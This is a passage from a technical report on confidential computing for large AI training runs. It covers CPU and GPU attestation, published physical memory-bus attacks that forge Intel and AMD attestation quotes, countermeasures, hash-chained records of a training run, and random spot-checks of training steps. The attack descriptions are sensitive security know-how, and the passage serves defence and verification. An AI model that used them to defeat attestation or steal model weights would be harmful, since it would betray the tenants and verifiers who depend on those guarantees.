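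**Storage.** The tenant can encrypt its dataset and checkpoints, and release the key only to virtual machines that pass attestation. In the C8s design's preferred method, the tenant runs its own key server. The certificate service forwards the virtual machine's attestation report to the key server, which checks it again and encrypts the data key for that virtual machine alone, so the certificate service cannot read it. Tenants whose key server can't do this can use a simpler method, in which the key passes briefly through the certificate service's protected memory.

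Authenticated encryption also detects any change to a file, but it doesn't show whether the file is the latest version. Suppose the training program saves checkpoints at steps 10,000 and 20,000, and the operator then resets the servers and returns only the first. That checkpoint decrypts and passes the authentication check, so training resumes from step 10,000 instead of step 20,000. At the end of training, returning an old checkpoint could lead the tenant to release a model that lacks its final stage of training. The operator could also mix files from the two checkpoints, and each file would still pass its own check.

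A single hash over all the files in a checkpoint prevents such mixtures. To prevent rollback, the program needs to record the latest hash somewhere the storage operator can't reset. The tenant's key server is a natural place, because the virtual machines have to contact it after a restart anyway. Asad and colleagues don't discuss rollback, and their certificate service would be a poor place for the record because it keeps its signing key only in memory and loses the key if all copies of the service stop at once.

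Checkpoints also have to move between GPU and CPU. Saving the example model's 1.12 terabytes means moving 140 gigabytes out of each GPU in one server, which would take about 12 seconds at Yin and Wang's confidential rate and 2.4 seconds at the normal rate. Loading can be much slower. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a language model of about 63 gigabytes with the default software, and 8.4 seconds after redesigning the loader to use several CUDA contexts. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, also found that three smaller models loaded significantly more slowly on an H100 in confidential mode.

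**Scheduler.** Asad and colleagues claim that a hostile Kubernetes control plane, which includes the scheduler, can only deny service. They support this with three defences in C8s. Software inside the trusted environment checks the hash of every program image against a signed list before the program starts, so the scheduler can't add a program that steals data. A server that the attacker adds to the cluster can't get a certificate. C8s also keeps sensitive keys out of Kubernetes' built-in store for secrets, which the control plane can read in plaintext.

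However, the claim is too strong for a training job. The check that Asad and colleagues describe covers the program image, but they mention no check on the settings that the scheduler passes to it. Without changing the program's hash, the scheduler could supply a different learning rate or dataset, which would change the resulting model, or a different address for the logs, which might expose data. It could also choose an old image with a known flaw if that image is still on the list. To limit the scheduler to denial of service, the tenant has to put the settings in the measured software or sign them, and promptly remove old images from the list.

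**Management controller.** The controller can change the server's firmware and the GPU's confidential setting, and these changes usually take effect at the next reset. A reset destroys the virtual machine and its keys, so the server has to pass attestation again before it can rejoin the job. The new report would show that the GPU had left confidential mode, or that a CPU or GPU component was out of date. The CPU and GPU reports don't cover the controller's own firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that motherboard vendors provide separate proof of its authenticity.

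In principle, then, the controller can only stop the job, provided the processor's protection from the rest of the server works as intended. Asad and colleagues class attacks through debugging ports as physical and exclude them, but if a server's board connects the controller to such a port, an attacker might be able to reach the port over the management network.

**Clock.** A virtual machine commonly gets the time from its host or the network, and the operator may control both. Suppose the tenant finds a flaw in its software and removes the old version's measurement from the list. Server 2 still runs that version, and its certificate expires at noon. If the operator holds server 1's clock at 11:00, server 1 will keep accepting the certificate. Expiry is the only form of revocation in C8s, so a false clock can keep a compromised server in the job and expose the gradients.

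Asad and colleagues don't address this attack. A processor can give a virtual machine a cycle counter that the host can't alter, but the counter measures only elapsed time, not the date. The virtual machine could request a signed timestamp from a server outside the operator's control, using a nonce to ensure the reply is fresh. The GPU's own timing function is no substitute, because NVIDIA describes it in its guide as inaccurate in confidential mode and advises against using it.

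## What remains of the guarantee when the attacker has physical access?

An operator that controls the network, the storage and the clock can usually open the servers too. Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against someone who places an interposer between a processor and its memory. This exclusion seemed to matter little while the equipment was expensive. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al.) cites an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for a working setup and presents one built for less than $1,000.

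TEE.fail became public in October 2025, the last of four physical attacks on server memory in eleven months. Two exploit overlapping addresses, and the other two exploit repeated ciphertexts.

### Overlapping addresses and repeated ciphertexts

BadRAM and Battering RAM both create memory aliases, the doubled addresses that let a hostile host write into protected memory.

In the BadRAM attack, a memory module reports more capacity than it has, and the surplus addresses become aliases of real ones. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025) broke SEV-SNP's attestation this way after accessing the module only once, and they put the total cost at about $10. According to SecurityWeek, SGX's protections stopped the researchers from replaying or corrupting data, but the researchers could still observe the pattern of writes.

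AMD treated BadRAM as a flaw. In December 2024, AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* listed firmware that searches for aliases after a reset. The attestation report gained a field showing that the search finished and found no aliases, so a verifier can reject any machine whose report lacks this confirmation.

Battering RAM evades the search because its interposer can create aliases after the search has finished. The new field is then still accurate about the search but no longer describes the current state of the memory. This is the physical version of a problem with launch measurements, which also describe a machine at one moment.

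WireTap and TEE.fail record ciphertexts on the memory bus without altering memory. They rely on deterministic encryption, under which the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

In the table, the memory type for BadRAM comes from TechRadar's *AMD VM security tools can be bypassed*, and the types for the other three attacks come from Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025). The cost of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works. The cost of WireTap comes from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the post by an engineer at Ritual.

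| | BadRAM | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | December 2024 | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Memory type | DDR4 and DDR5 | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| TEEs affected | SEV-SNP; SGX only slightly | SGX and SEV-SNP | SGX | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |
| Physical access needed | Once, to a memory module; possibly none if the module is unlocked | An interposer in the server | An interposer in the server | An interposer in the server |
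| Reported cost | About $10 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Result | Broken SEV-SNP attestation | Read and write access to SGX memory; SEV-SNP guests exposed | An SGX attestation key | An Intel provisioning key; secrets from an SEV-SNP guest |
| Vendor response | AMD issued firmware | Out of scope for both vendors | Out of scope for Intel | Out of scope for both vendors |

The physical work is only part of each attack. Chuang and colleagues also modified the server's operating system to control when the protected program ran. An outsider who slipped into a data center for an hour would lack that control, but an operator or a corrupt administrator would have it.

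### What TEE.fail recovered from Intel and AMD systems

The team attacked servers with fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5. On the Intel machine, it took the Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel certifies for each platform. This key sits near the top of the chain that makes a quote believable:

1. Intel's root certificate leads to a certificate for the platform's provisioning key.
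2. An Intel-signed enclave holds the provisioning key and uses it to certify a second key, which belongs to the Quoting Enclave.
3. The Quoting Enclave signs quotes with the second key.

During signing, a program looks up values in a small table, and the secret key determines which value it needs next. Because equal values gave equal ciphertexts, Chuang and colleagues could match each lookup to a table entry and reconstruct the key after observing only one signing operation.

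An attacker with the provisioning key could create a second key and certify it as if it belonged to a real Quoting Enclave. They could then use any computer to sign any text in the format of a quote, and a verifier checking the signatures back to Intel would find them all valid. Keeping the signing key inside software that reports measurements accurately normally prevents false ones, but a signature cannot show that the key has left that software.

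A fresh nonce doesn't prevent forgery, because the forger copies it into the false quote. Checking the patch level doesn't help either, since the key came from a fully updated machine. According to the Ritual engineer's post, the researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate". A careful verifier would reject those measurements, but the forger could just as easily write in the expected ones.

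A dishonest operator could use one stolen key to forge quotes for any number of machines, but the quotes would all carry the same platform identity. The example cluster's tenant would notice the repetition if it expected 128 different identities and compared them. To avoid this, the operator would have to extract a key from each server. The attack takes about 15 minutes according to the post, so extracting all 128 keys would take about 32 hours.

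AMD's Zen 5 processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a guest's encrypted memory. It doesn't stop an interposer from reading the ciphertext outside the processor. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running in an SEV-SNP guest. The signing code already ran in constant time, the standard precaution against side channels, so following the vendors' usual advice to programmers wasn't enough to protect the keys.

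The researchers did not report extracting the key that signs AMD's attestation reports, which belongs to the separate security processor. The signature on an SEV-SNP report could therefore remain genuine under this attack, but that would give a tenant limited protection. In the attestation procedure described at the start, the virtual machine puts its public key in the report, and the tenant encrypts its data key to that public key. An attacker who extracted the matching private key from the guest's memory could decrypt the data key without forging a report. The researchers didn't demonstrate this on a training system, but they took a comparable private key from an SGX program belonging to Secret, a blockchain network, and used it to obtain the network's master key without attacking Intel's own enclaves.

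### The borrowed GPU report

Chuang and colleagues then attacked dstack, the software that Yin and Wang used to launch confidential virtual machines on their B300 server. Dstack combines a TDX quote with NVIDIA's attestation. The researchers used a forged TDX quote, obtained the NVIDIA attestation from a different computer, and presented that attestation as their own. Two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

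The GPU report used in the attack came from a genuine GPU and had a valid NVIDIA signature, so the attackers didn't have to break the GPU. The five-step argument for combining the CPU and GPU reports begins with a CPU quote showing that known, honest software obtained the GPU's report from the GPU it was using. Once an attacker can forge that quote, there may be no such software, and the remaining steps are unsupported.

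| Evidence | State after TEE.fail |
|---|---|
| The GPU's fused identity key | Not reported extracted |
| The GPU's report on its own firmware and mode | Still valid for the GPU that signed it |
| The TDX quote | Forgeable by anyone with a stolen provisioning key |
| The claim that this GPU ran this workload in confidential mode | Unsupported if the attacker can forge the quote |

The attack would still work if NVIDIA replaced every GPU's signing key, because the attacker presents a report signed by another GPU and never needs the key itself. Checking reports against a list of the tenant's expected GPUs would expose one that came from someone else's machine. However, an operator could still have a listed GPU answer the attestation request while the work ran on a different GPU.

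Goodin (2025), in the news article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, groups NVIDIA's confidential computing with Intel's and AMD's as products that cheap physical attacks can defeat. That grouping is fair from the point of view of a customer who bought the combined product, but it is less accurate about NVIDIA's chip, because TEE.fail did not read the GPU's memory or get past its firewall.

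The researchers used dstack in their tests rather than Intel's joint service with NVIDIA. That service also starts by checking the TDX quote, so it would presumably have accepted the same combination unless the customer's rules restricted which platforms and GPUs were allowed.

### NVIDIA's goal and the CPU vendors' exclusions

Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, which appeared two months before TEE.fail, states the goal that interposers on PCI Express and DDR memory should not be able to leak data or code. None of the four attacks touched PCI Express, so the published results are consistent with that part of the goal. They are not consistent with the part about DDR memory, because TEE.fail used a DDR interposer to leak secrets from both Intel and AMD servers.

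NVIDIA's confidential mode requires an Intel or AMD processor, and neither company claims to protect against physical attacks on the memory bus. Intel wrote that TEE.fail did not change its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Its announcement lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms. Intel had already said that it did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations, and AMD announced none for Battering RAM either.

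A customer who reads only the GPU vendor's document could therefore expect a protection that no supplier in the chain promises. The exclusions also matter after an attack is disclosed, because without a CVE or a new minimum version, ordinary verification rules will keep accepting the affected machines. Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future because, they report, Intel says microcode cannot fix the memory encryption engine in current processors.

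### New attacks in 2026

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, a team that included several of the Battering RAM researchers, published *DDRop*, an active attack on DDR5. It uses an interposer to drop selected writes to memory, so the processor later reads the old contents, which still decrypt correctly. Section 2's example of a training program whose batch counter returns to an earlier value is this kind of failure, although the researchers chose more damaging targets. On TDX, they switched a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and forged its attestation reports.

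DDRop doesn't need to read ciphertext or find a bug in the victim's software. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which an attentive user might have noticed, but DDRop's runs at full speed. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts the cost at under $200 and reports a more limited effect on SEV-SNP. Both vendors again placed the attack outside their threat models.

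Other attacks disclosed that year needed no physical access. Fabricked, from ETH Zurich, misdirects memory traffic inside AMD's processors during start-up, so the Reverse Map Table never gets its correct initial contents. A malicious host could then read guest memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that AMD assigned a CVE and listed firmware updates for three processor generations. This appears to be the routing flaw for which a verifier can already require minimum firmware versions. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described a related attack that also produces valid reports, by sending the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls.

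*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a third software attack, which extracts the root seed of AMD's attestation key from EPYC Milan processors. TEE.fail had not obtained that key. Each signing key is derived from the seed and the firmware version, so someone with the seed should be able to compute the keys for newer versions too, and sign reports that show a patched machine. Updating the firmware would not restore trust in a chip whose seed had already leaked.

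AMD's threat model includes a malicious host, so AMD published a fix for Fabricked, and a tenant can check for it. Attacks like Fabricked weaken the case for relying on a guarded building, because a rogue administrator could carry them out without touching the hardware.

### Which countermeasures help a tenant

Neither CPU vendor will fix the memory attacks in current processors, so the remedies depend on who has physical access to the servers and how much a tenant can learn about them.

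| Countermeasure | When the operator is honest | When the operator is the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Keeps outsiders and most staff away from the memory | Fails |
| A list of approved CPUs | Rejects keys stolen from machines elsewhere | Fails, because the operator can attack a listed CPU |
| Proof of location | Shows that a machine belongs to a known site | Fails against tampering at that site |
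| Revocation | Stops a stolen key after someone discovers the theft | Fails while the theft stays secret |
| Intel's cryptographic integrity mode | Can block aliasing attacks | The same, but not attacks that only record ciphertexts |
| Memory with varying encryption and replay protection | Would stop all five memory attacks | Would also work, but current server processors lack it |

A large cloud provider's guards and access controls give its tenants real protection. The Ritual engineer describes six layers of physical access control at Google's data centers, along with biometric checks and constant surveillance. An attacker would need equipment, a way in and control of the host, and each additional person involved is a potential witness. But if the attack takes only 15 minutes, there is little time to catch an insider.

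The post also raises legal compulsion. It reports over 11,000 US national security letters in 2023, which demand records and forbid the recipient to disclose the demand. That figure shows that secret demands for records are routine, but not how often a government orders a provider to tamper with a server.

**Lists of approved machines.** An attestation report proves that a processor is genuine but not who has it. The post's author points out that anyone can run Google's published firmware on their own server and obtain a TDX quote that looks like one from Google's cloud. A list of approved machines closes this gap. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes one that works as follows:

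1. The organization that runs a server reads the processor's unique identifier from evidence signed by the chip's manufacturer.
2. It signs a certificate containing that identifier and publishes it.
3. The verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then checks that its identifier matches one in the organization's certificates.
4. If the organization sells a server or suspects an attack, it withdraws the certificate itself, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

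The manufacturer's certificate ties each key to its machine's identifier, so a forger can't use a key stolen from a machine in someone's garage to impersonate a listed server. Sakurai measured an added delay of about 5 milliseconds on TDX and SGX, and compares this with 300 to 550 milliseconds for designs that use a separate security chip or a software version of one. Neither delay would matter to a tenant attesting 128 servers at the start of a month-long run.

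Sakurai assumes that no attacker can touch the organization's machines. A dishonest operator could sign the certificate for a server, extract the server's key and use it to sign quotes for software running outside any TEE. The identifier would match, because it would belong to a listed machine.

Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsements, also has the owner sign a processor's identifier. The Ritual engineer complained that Intel had not released the tools, but according to Sakurai, Intel was shipping them with its attestation software by September 2026. AMD's provider-specific signing key does something similar for enrolled cloud companies, though it hides which chip signed. These schemes cover only CPUs, so a tenant would need a separate list for its GPUs.

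An owner's certificate relies on the owner's claim about where the server is. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of blockchain companies, sends people to confirm that a particular processor is at the stated provider, and plans to record the results in a shared register. These independent inspections make it harder for a small operator to pass off a home server as one in a data center. When the post appeared, only the human inspections were in operation, while automatic checks and continuous monitoring were still planned.

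A site visit shows where the processor was that day, but not who opened the server the following week. Continuous monitoring could help if the operator couldn't interfere with the sensors. However, confirming the processor's location doesn't protect it from attackers on the staff there.

Blockchain networks adopted these measures quickly because many of them had let anyone with a valid quote join. According to the post, every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already had a further control on who could join or added one. Its author works in this industry and says the same problem affects his own company. A tenant of a major cloud was better off from the start because it chose its operator.

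If Intel learns that a provisioning key has leaked, verifiers can reject that platform. But someone has to discover the leak first, and a passive interposer leaves no trace in the quotes the machine later produces. Intel's two announcements don't describe how an owner should recover an affected server. In the Intel forum post *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a user named Elod asked which recovery procedures the company supports and how long they take.

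One possible defense is an SGX factory reset, which gives the platform a new identifier and invalidates old ownership endorsements. Sakurai suggests that organizations reset new servers before using them, in case someone extracted a key during delivery. This protects against a past theft by someone else, but not against the operator, who can repeat the attack after the reset.

Intel recommends its cryptographic integrity mode as additional protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. The third-generation processors that Battering RAM attacked don't have this mode. The mode checks for changes but doesn't vary the ciphertext, so it cannot stop WireTap or TEE.fail from matching repeated values. It probably doesn't stop DDRop either, since it has no defence against physical replay.

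De Meulemeester and Wilke name two more thorough remedies, stronger cryptography and memory built into the same package as the processor. They say Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned the stronger cryptography. The first SGX processors used it, until Intel gave it up to protect more memory. Chuang and colleagues call for research into encryption that would offer the stronger protection for the larger memory. NVIDIA's GPUs already use in-package memory, but it limits how much memory a processor can have, and nobody can add more later.

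*SecDDR* (2022), an academic proposal, puts part of the defence in the memory module. The processor and the module agree on a key each time the server powers up and use it to authenticate traffic on the bus, so an interposer cannot alter that traffic unnoticed. Authentication alone would not hide repeated ciphertexts, so the processor would still need encryption that produces a different ciphertext each time the same data is written. The module's maker would also become part of the trusted computing base. In one variant, a trusted system integrator enters the module's key by hand, which would be unsafe if the integrator and the attacker were the same company.

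TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a sensor layer that AMD has announced for the back of some Versal chips, which are for defense, networking and industrial systems. The layer detects attempts to reach the silicon and stops the chip from starting after tampering. AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027 and cautions that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. The announcement does not cover the EPYC server processors that run SEV-SNP, and a sensor on the silicon would not by itself detect an interposer in a memory slot.

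## What can an attested cluster prove about a training run?

If nobody tampers with the example cluster's hardware and no signing key leaks, the owner can supply 1,152 sound reports on its CPUs and GPUs. These reports describe the devices and the software they loaded, but a verifier usually wants to know about the training run itself, such as what data it used and how much computing it took. The table lists six claims an owner might make, starting with the easiest to support.

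| Claim | Evidence needed | Assumption that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| These devices are genuine | Signed CPU and GPU reports, checked against a list of expected identities | Nobody has stolen a key or relayed a report |
| They loaded this software | Measurements that match a build the verifier can reproduce | The measured code checks everything it loads later |
| This checkpoint came from this code and data | Hashes of the inputs and outputs, signed by the measured software | Nobody altered the software after launch |
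| The weights did not leave | Code that encrypts every output, and a list of who holds the keys | No server has an exploitable bug |
| The run used no more than a stated amount of compute | A count of the steps, compared with the time taken and the hardware's capacity | The starting weights and data contain no undeclared training |
| No other training took place | A complete account of the chips the owner could use | No unlisted chips exist |

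The last three claims are harder to prove, partly because they are about something not happening. A signed hash can show that a server read a certain file, but to show that the weights never left, a verifier has to rule out every way they could have left the 128 servers.

Even proving which software was loaded takes more than a launch measurement. Asad and colleagues point out that a virtual machine often downloads its container image, the package that holds the program, after starting. The launch measurement therefore doesn't cover the image. One remedy is to put a list of permitted image hashes into the measured configuration. Another is to put the customer's public key there, so that the virtual machine runs any image the customer has signed. The key suits a customer that changes its programs often, because a new program doesn't require a new measured configuration. An inspector should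 insist on the list, because the customer's signature shows only that the customer approved the program.

### Tying a checkpoint to its code and data

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built a prototype that connects a trained model to its inputs. Software in a TDX virtual machine hashes the training data, the settings, the model's architecture and the tokenizer, which splits text into fragments. The software trains the model on an H100 and hashes the result. It then requests a TDX quote that covers these hashes, the GPU's attestation token and a challenge from whoever requested the run. A verifier that knows the software can conclude that the software produced this model from those inputs.

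The data are the hardest part to measure. A large dataset stays on the operator's disks during training, so the operator could let the software hash the correct files and then replace them with others. To prevent this, the software has to hash each record as it reads it. But training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order.

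Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, which ignores order:

MSH = ∏ h(b)^m(b)

Here h turns a record b into a number in a large finite field, m(b) counts how often the program read that record, and the product runs over all the records. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the order of the reads doesn't affect the hash. The software also joins each record to its index before hashing, so if it requests record 12 and the operator returns record 40, the final hash will be wrong.

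The formula implies that if 128 servers each read a different part of the dataset, the product of their 128 hashes equals the hash of the whole dataset, although the team tested only one server. The hash does not show the order in which the model saw the data. The training program and its random seed determine that order, so the record of the run must include the seed.

Hashing records one by one can be slow. When Chantasantitam and colleagues prepared a small part of a book dataset for training, hashing each record added 60 percent to the running time, while loading everything into protected memory and hashing it once added 0.4 percent. In training, the GPU's work takes so much longer that the hashing hardly matters, and they report overheads below 11 percent for common operations. The largest model they trained from scratch was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on one GPU. They exclude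 physical attacks and side channels.

### A record for the whole cluster

Suppose the example's 70-billion-parameter model trains for 30 days on five trillion tokens. At about 13 seconds per step, the run takes roughly 200,000 steps. At four bytes per token, the dataset is 20 terabytes, or 156 gigabytes per server. That may fit in memory, which would allow the less demanding method of hashing.

No published system appears to produce a complete record of such a run, but existing techniques could be combined as follows.

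1. *Image.* All 128 servers start from the same measured image, which permits only one training program.
2. *Manifest.* Before the run, the owner gives the verifier the hash of a list that fixes the program, settings, seed, starting weights, dataset hash, and expected CPUs and GPUs.
3. *Admission.* Each server includes the manifest's hash in its CPU report and checks its own eight GPUs. It exchanges gradients only over attested channels, with servers that reported the same manifest.
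4. *Checkpoints.* Every 1,000 steps, or about every 3.6 hours, each server hashes its training state and signs a new entry in the record.
5. *Replacement.* A new server passes attestation before it receives any key, and the next entry names it.
6. *Completion.* The last entry contains the hash of the final weights, and the servers produce fresh reports.

The entries form a chain:

L(i) = H(L(i−1), W(i), D(i), M(i), N(i))

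H is an ordinary hash and L(i−1) is the previous entry. W(i) is the hash of the weights and optimizer state, D(i) is the multiset hash of the data so far, M(i) lists the current servers and their GPUs, and N(i) is a fresh nonce from the verifier. Because each entry's hash covers the previous entry, the owner can't remove or reorder entries unnoticed. The nonce shows that the entry is fresh, and the verifier's own clock shows when it arrived, so the verifier doesn't need to trust the cluster's clock.

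The servers sign entries with keys named in their CPU reports. An attacker who steals such a key on day 20 can't change the entries that the verifier received on day 10. If the owner delivered the entire chain only at the end, the entries would not have this protection.

Suppose server 57 fails at step 62,400. The job returns to the checkpoint from step 62,000, and the replacement server supplies one CPU report and eight GPU reports. The data hash also returns to its earlier value, because otherwise the final product would count some records twice. The record should still include the 400 abandoned steps, because they used computing time. Otherwise, the owner could pass off undeclared work as time lost to a failure.

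The starting weights also matter. If the program generates them at random from a published seed, anyone can regenerate them and check their hash. If the owner supplies a file instead, the hash identifies the file but doesn't show where the weights came from, and they could be the result of months of earlier training.

Even with a complete record, an inspector might still have only the hash of a secret dataset, which doesn't reveal its contents. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) adds a second fingerprint of the data that lets a verifier check whether a given passage was used in training. For a verifier who sees only the final model, Liu and Sharma claim protection against undeclared additions but not against a false statement that the trainer left a passage out.

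### Software that misbehaves after launch

The record is only as reliable as the software that writes it, and that software has to work correctly for 30 days after its launch measurement. StackWarp showed how a host could take over the CPU side during that time. Programs on the GPU can also work incorrectly while they run.

If a GPU kernel copies more values into an array than the array can hold, the extra values can overwrite the address the program should return to. Whoever controls the input can then redirect the program to other code. Researchers have demonstrated this attack on NVIDIA GPUs. The kernel's hash doesn't change, because the attack reuses code that is already there.

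*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the path a program takes as well as the code it loads. The team, most of whom work at NVIDIA, first maps all the permitted jumps between blocks of code. During the run, added instructions record which blocks execute, and a verifier checks each jump against the map. This method is called control-flow attestation, and earlier versions covered only CPUs.

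A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so recording each one's path would produce far too much data. NVIDIA GPUs execute threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the active threads in a warp follow the same instructions. WarpGuard therefore has one thread record the path for the whole warp. If the threads split at a branch, each subgroup makes its own record.

It also checks the point where the CPU program starts a GPU kernel. An attacker there could start a different but genuine kernel, or change the number of threads, without causing an invalid jump on either processor.

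| Attack | Does a hash of the kernel reveal it? | WarpGuard's check |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting the CPU program | No | The map of CPU jumps |
| Redirecting a GPU kernel | No | The map of GPU jumps |
| Altering a kernel before it starts | Yes, if taken at each start | A hash taken at each start |
| Starting the wrong genuine kernel | No | A list of kernels permitted at that point in the program |
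| Changing the number of threads | No | A list of permitted settings |

Lindenmeier and colleagues tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board for robots and similar devices. They reproduced the return-address attack, and the verifier detected the invalid jump. They argued for the last three rows of the table but did not demonstrate them. The prototype collected the CPU's records but did not check them, and a person had to compare each kernel start with the permitted list.

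The overhead would be prohibitive for large-scale training, although the paper calls it moderate. Recording every block slowed eight image-processing models by a factor of 15.5 to 120, and recording only function calls slowed them by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9. Even at 1.9, the 30-day run would take 57 days. Most of the overhead came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording instructions, so dedicated hardware might reduce it greatly.

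PyTorch can compile new GPU kernels during a training run, and WarpGuard has no map for these. A hijacked GPU kernel might also erase the records before the CPU collects them. WarpGuard trusts the operating system and the GPU driver, so it can't detect a host that has taken over the guest's operating system kernel. It also can't detect an attacker who only changes the learning rate in memory, because that causes no invalid jump.

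### One bad server among 128

Suppose an attacker compromises each server independently with probability p. All n servers stay safe with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance for each server | 128 servers | 1,280 servers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.3% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 12% | 72% |
| 1% | 72% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the chance that at least one of 1,280 servers is compromised at 1 percent, each server's chance of compromise could be no more than about 1 in 127,000.

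The assumption that servers are compromised independently describes a cluster poorly, because the servers usually have the same processor, firmware and software image, and a flaw in any of these affects all of them. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of a shared flaw that compromises every server, in addition to the independent 0.1 percent chance for each one. The chance that at least one of the 128 servers is compromised rises only from 12 to 14 percent, but the chance that all 128 are compromised rises from practically zero (10⁻³⁸⁴) to 2 percent. The assumption also fits a dishonest owner poorly, because an owner can pick one server and work on it until an attack succeeds.

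Using processors from both Intel and AMD makes a single flaw less likely to expose every server, so the Intel and AMD servers can check each other's results. But it also lets an attacker steal the weights by breaking either design.

One compromised server is enough to break confidentiality. Each server holds a complete copy of the model, and an attacker could copy the 140 gigabytes of weights out over a 10-gigabit connection in under two minutes. The attacker would also see that server's share of the training data. Dividing the model among several servers doesn't necessarily protect the weights, because in fully sharded training each GPU still fetches the missing weights as it needs them.

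The effect on integrity depends on how the servers combine their gradients. Averaging divides each server's contribution by 128, but a bad server can cancel this by making its false gradient 128 times larger. Limiting the size of each contribution would help, but the other servers can't enforce a limit in a ring all-reduce because they receive partial sums, not individual gradients.

Every piece of the gradients passes through every server in the ring. If a bad server alters the finished sums while passing them on, the copies of the model diverge, and the weight hashes in the next checkpoint entry won't match. If it alters an unfinished sum, all 128 servers receive the same wrong result, so their hashes match. To find this kind of error, someone has to repeat the calculation.

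### Rechecking part of the run

With the training state before a step, the batch of data and the program, a verifier can repeat the step on hardware it trusts and compare the results. It doesn't have to repeat them all. Suppose someone has falsified a fraction f of the steps, and the verifier picks k steps at random. Each pick lands on an honest step with probability 1 − f, so all k miss the false ones with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

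1 − (1 − f)^k

If the attacker falsified 1 percent of the steps (f) and the verifier rechecks 300 (k), the probability of catching at least one false step is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 percent. In the example, 1 percent is 2,000 steps, and 300 rechecks repeat 0.15 percent of the run. For the same 95 percent probability, the verifier would need 29 rechecks if the attacker falsified 10 percent of the steps, and about 3,000 if the attacker falsified 0.1 percent. If only one step were false, the verifier would have to repeat 95 percent of the run.

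A few false training steps can be enough to do harm. Liu and Sharma cite research showing that the number of poisoned samples needed to attack a language model stays nearly constant as models grow. One step in the example processes 25 million tokens, so it could contain all of those samples.

The verifier also needs the training state from just before each step it picks. Saving all 1.12 terabytes at every step would take 224 petabytes. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the total falls to 224 terabytes, but the verifier has to repeat whole 1,000-step intervals. An attacker could put all 2,000 false steps into two of the 200 intervals. If the verifier repeated ten intervals, or 5 percent of the run, it would have only a 10 percent chance of picking at least one of those two.

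Liu and Sharma avoid this by choosing the steps during the run. Their software copies the training state before each step and keeps the copy only if it selects that step for a recheck. It also records a short fingerprint of the weights before and after every step, so that the owner can't swap in a different model between steps. When the software rechecked 1 percent of steps, training a model of about two billion parameters on two H100s took up to 19 percent longer and used up to 11 percent more memory.

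In Liu and Sharma's tests, rechecking caught nearly all harmful changes to the data, but they spread the changes evenly over the run. If an attacker put all the changes into one step, a recheck rate of 1 percent would catch it one time in a hundred. The practical version also relies on a deliberately obscured program on the trainer's own machine instead of a TEE. It assumes that the trainer can't extract or alter the program's code, which is a weak assumption when the trainer has months to study it. Running the program in an attested virtual machine would replace this assumption with trust in the hardware. However, copying the example's full training state out of the GPUs takes about 12 seconds in confidential mode, nearly as long as a step.

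Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace rechecking, since they let someone prove mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. But they are still too slow for large models. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the overhead can exceed a factor of 1,000 even for a model with 10 million parameters.

### Using a trusted CPU to check an untrusted GPU

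Ge and colleagues designed a system for GPUs without attestation, such as the A100. The system checks whether a company has trained a model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. The training software clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C, averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to leave it out and claim to have added it.

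In this design, a confidential virtual machine keeps the official copy of the training state while an ordinary GPU does most of the work.

1. The GPU computes, clips and averages the gradients, and sends the result to the virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine rejects any result longer than C, apart from a tiny allowance for rounding, because an average of clipped gradients can't exceed that length.
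3. It makes a secret random choice, with probability p, about whether to recheck the step. Rechecks run on the CPU in the background.
4. It releases the random seed for the noise, and both sides update the model.
5. At the end, it certifies the model only if every recheck has passed.

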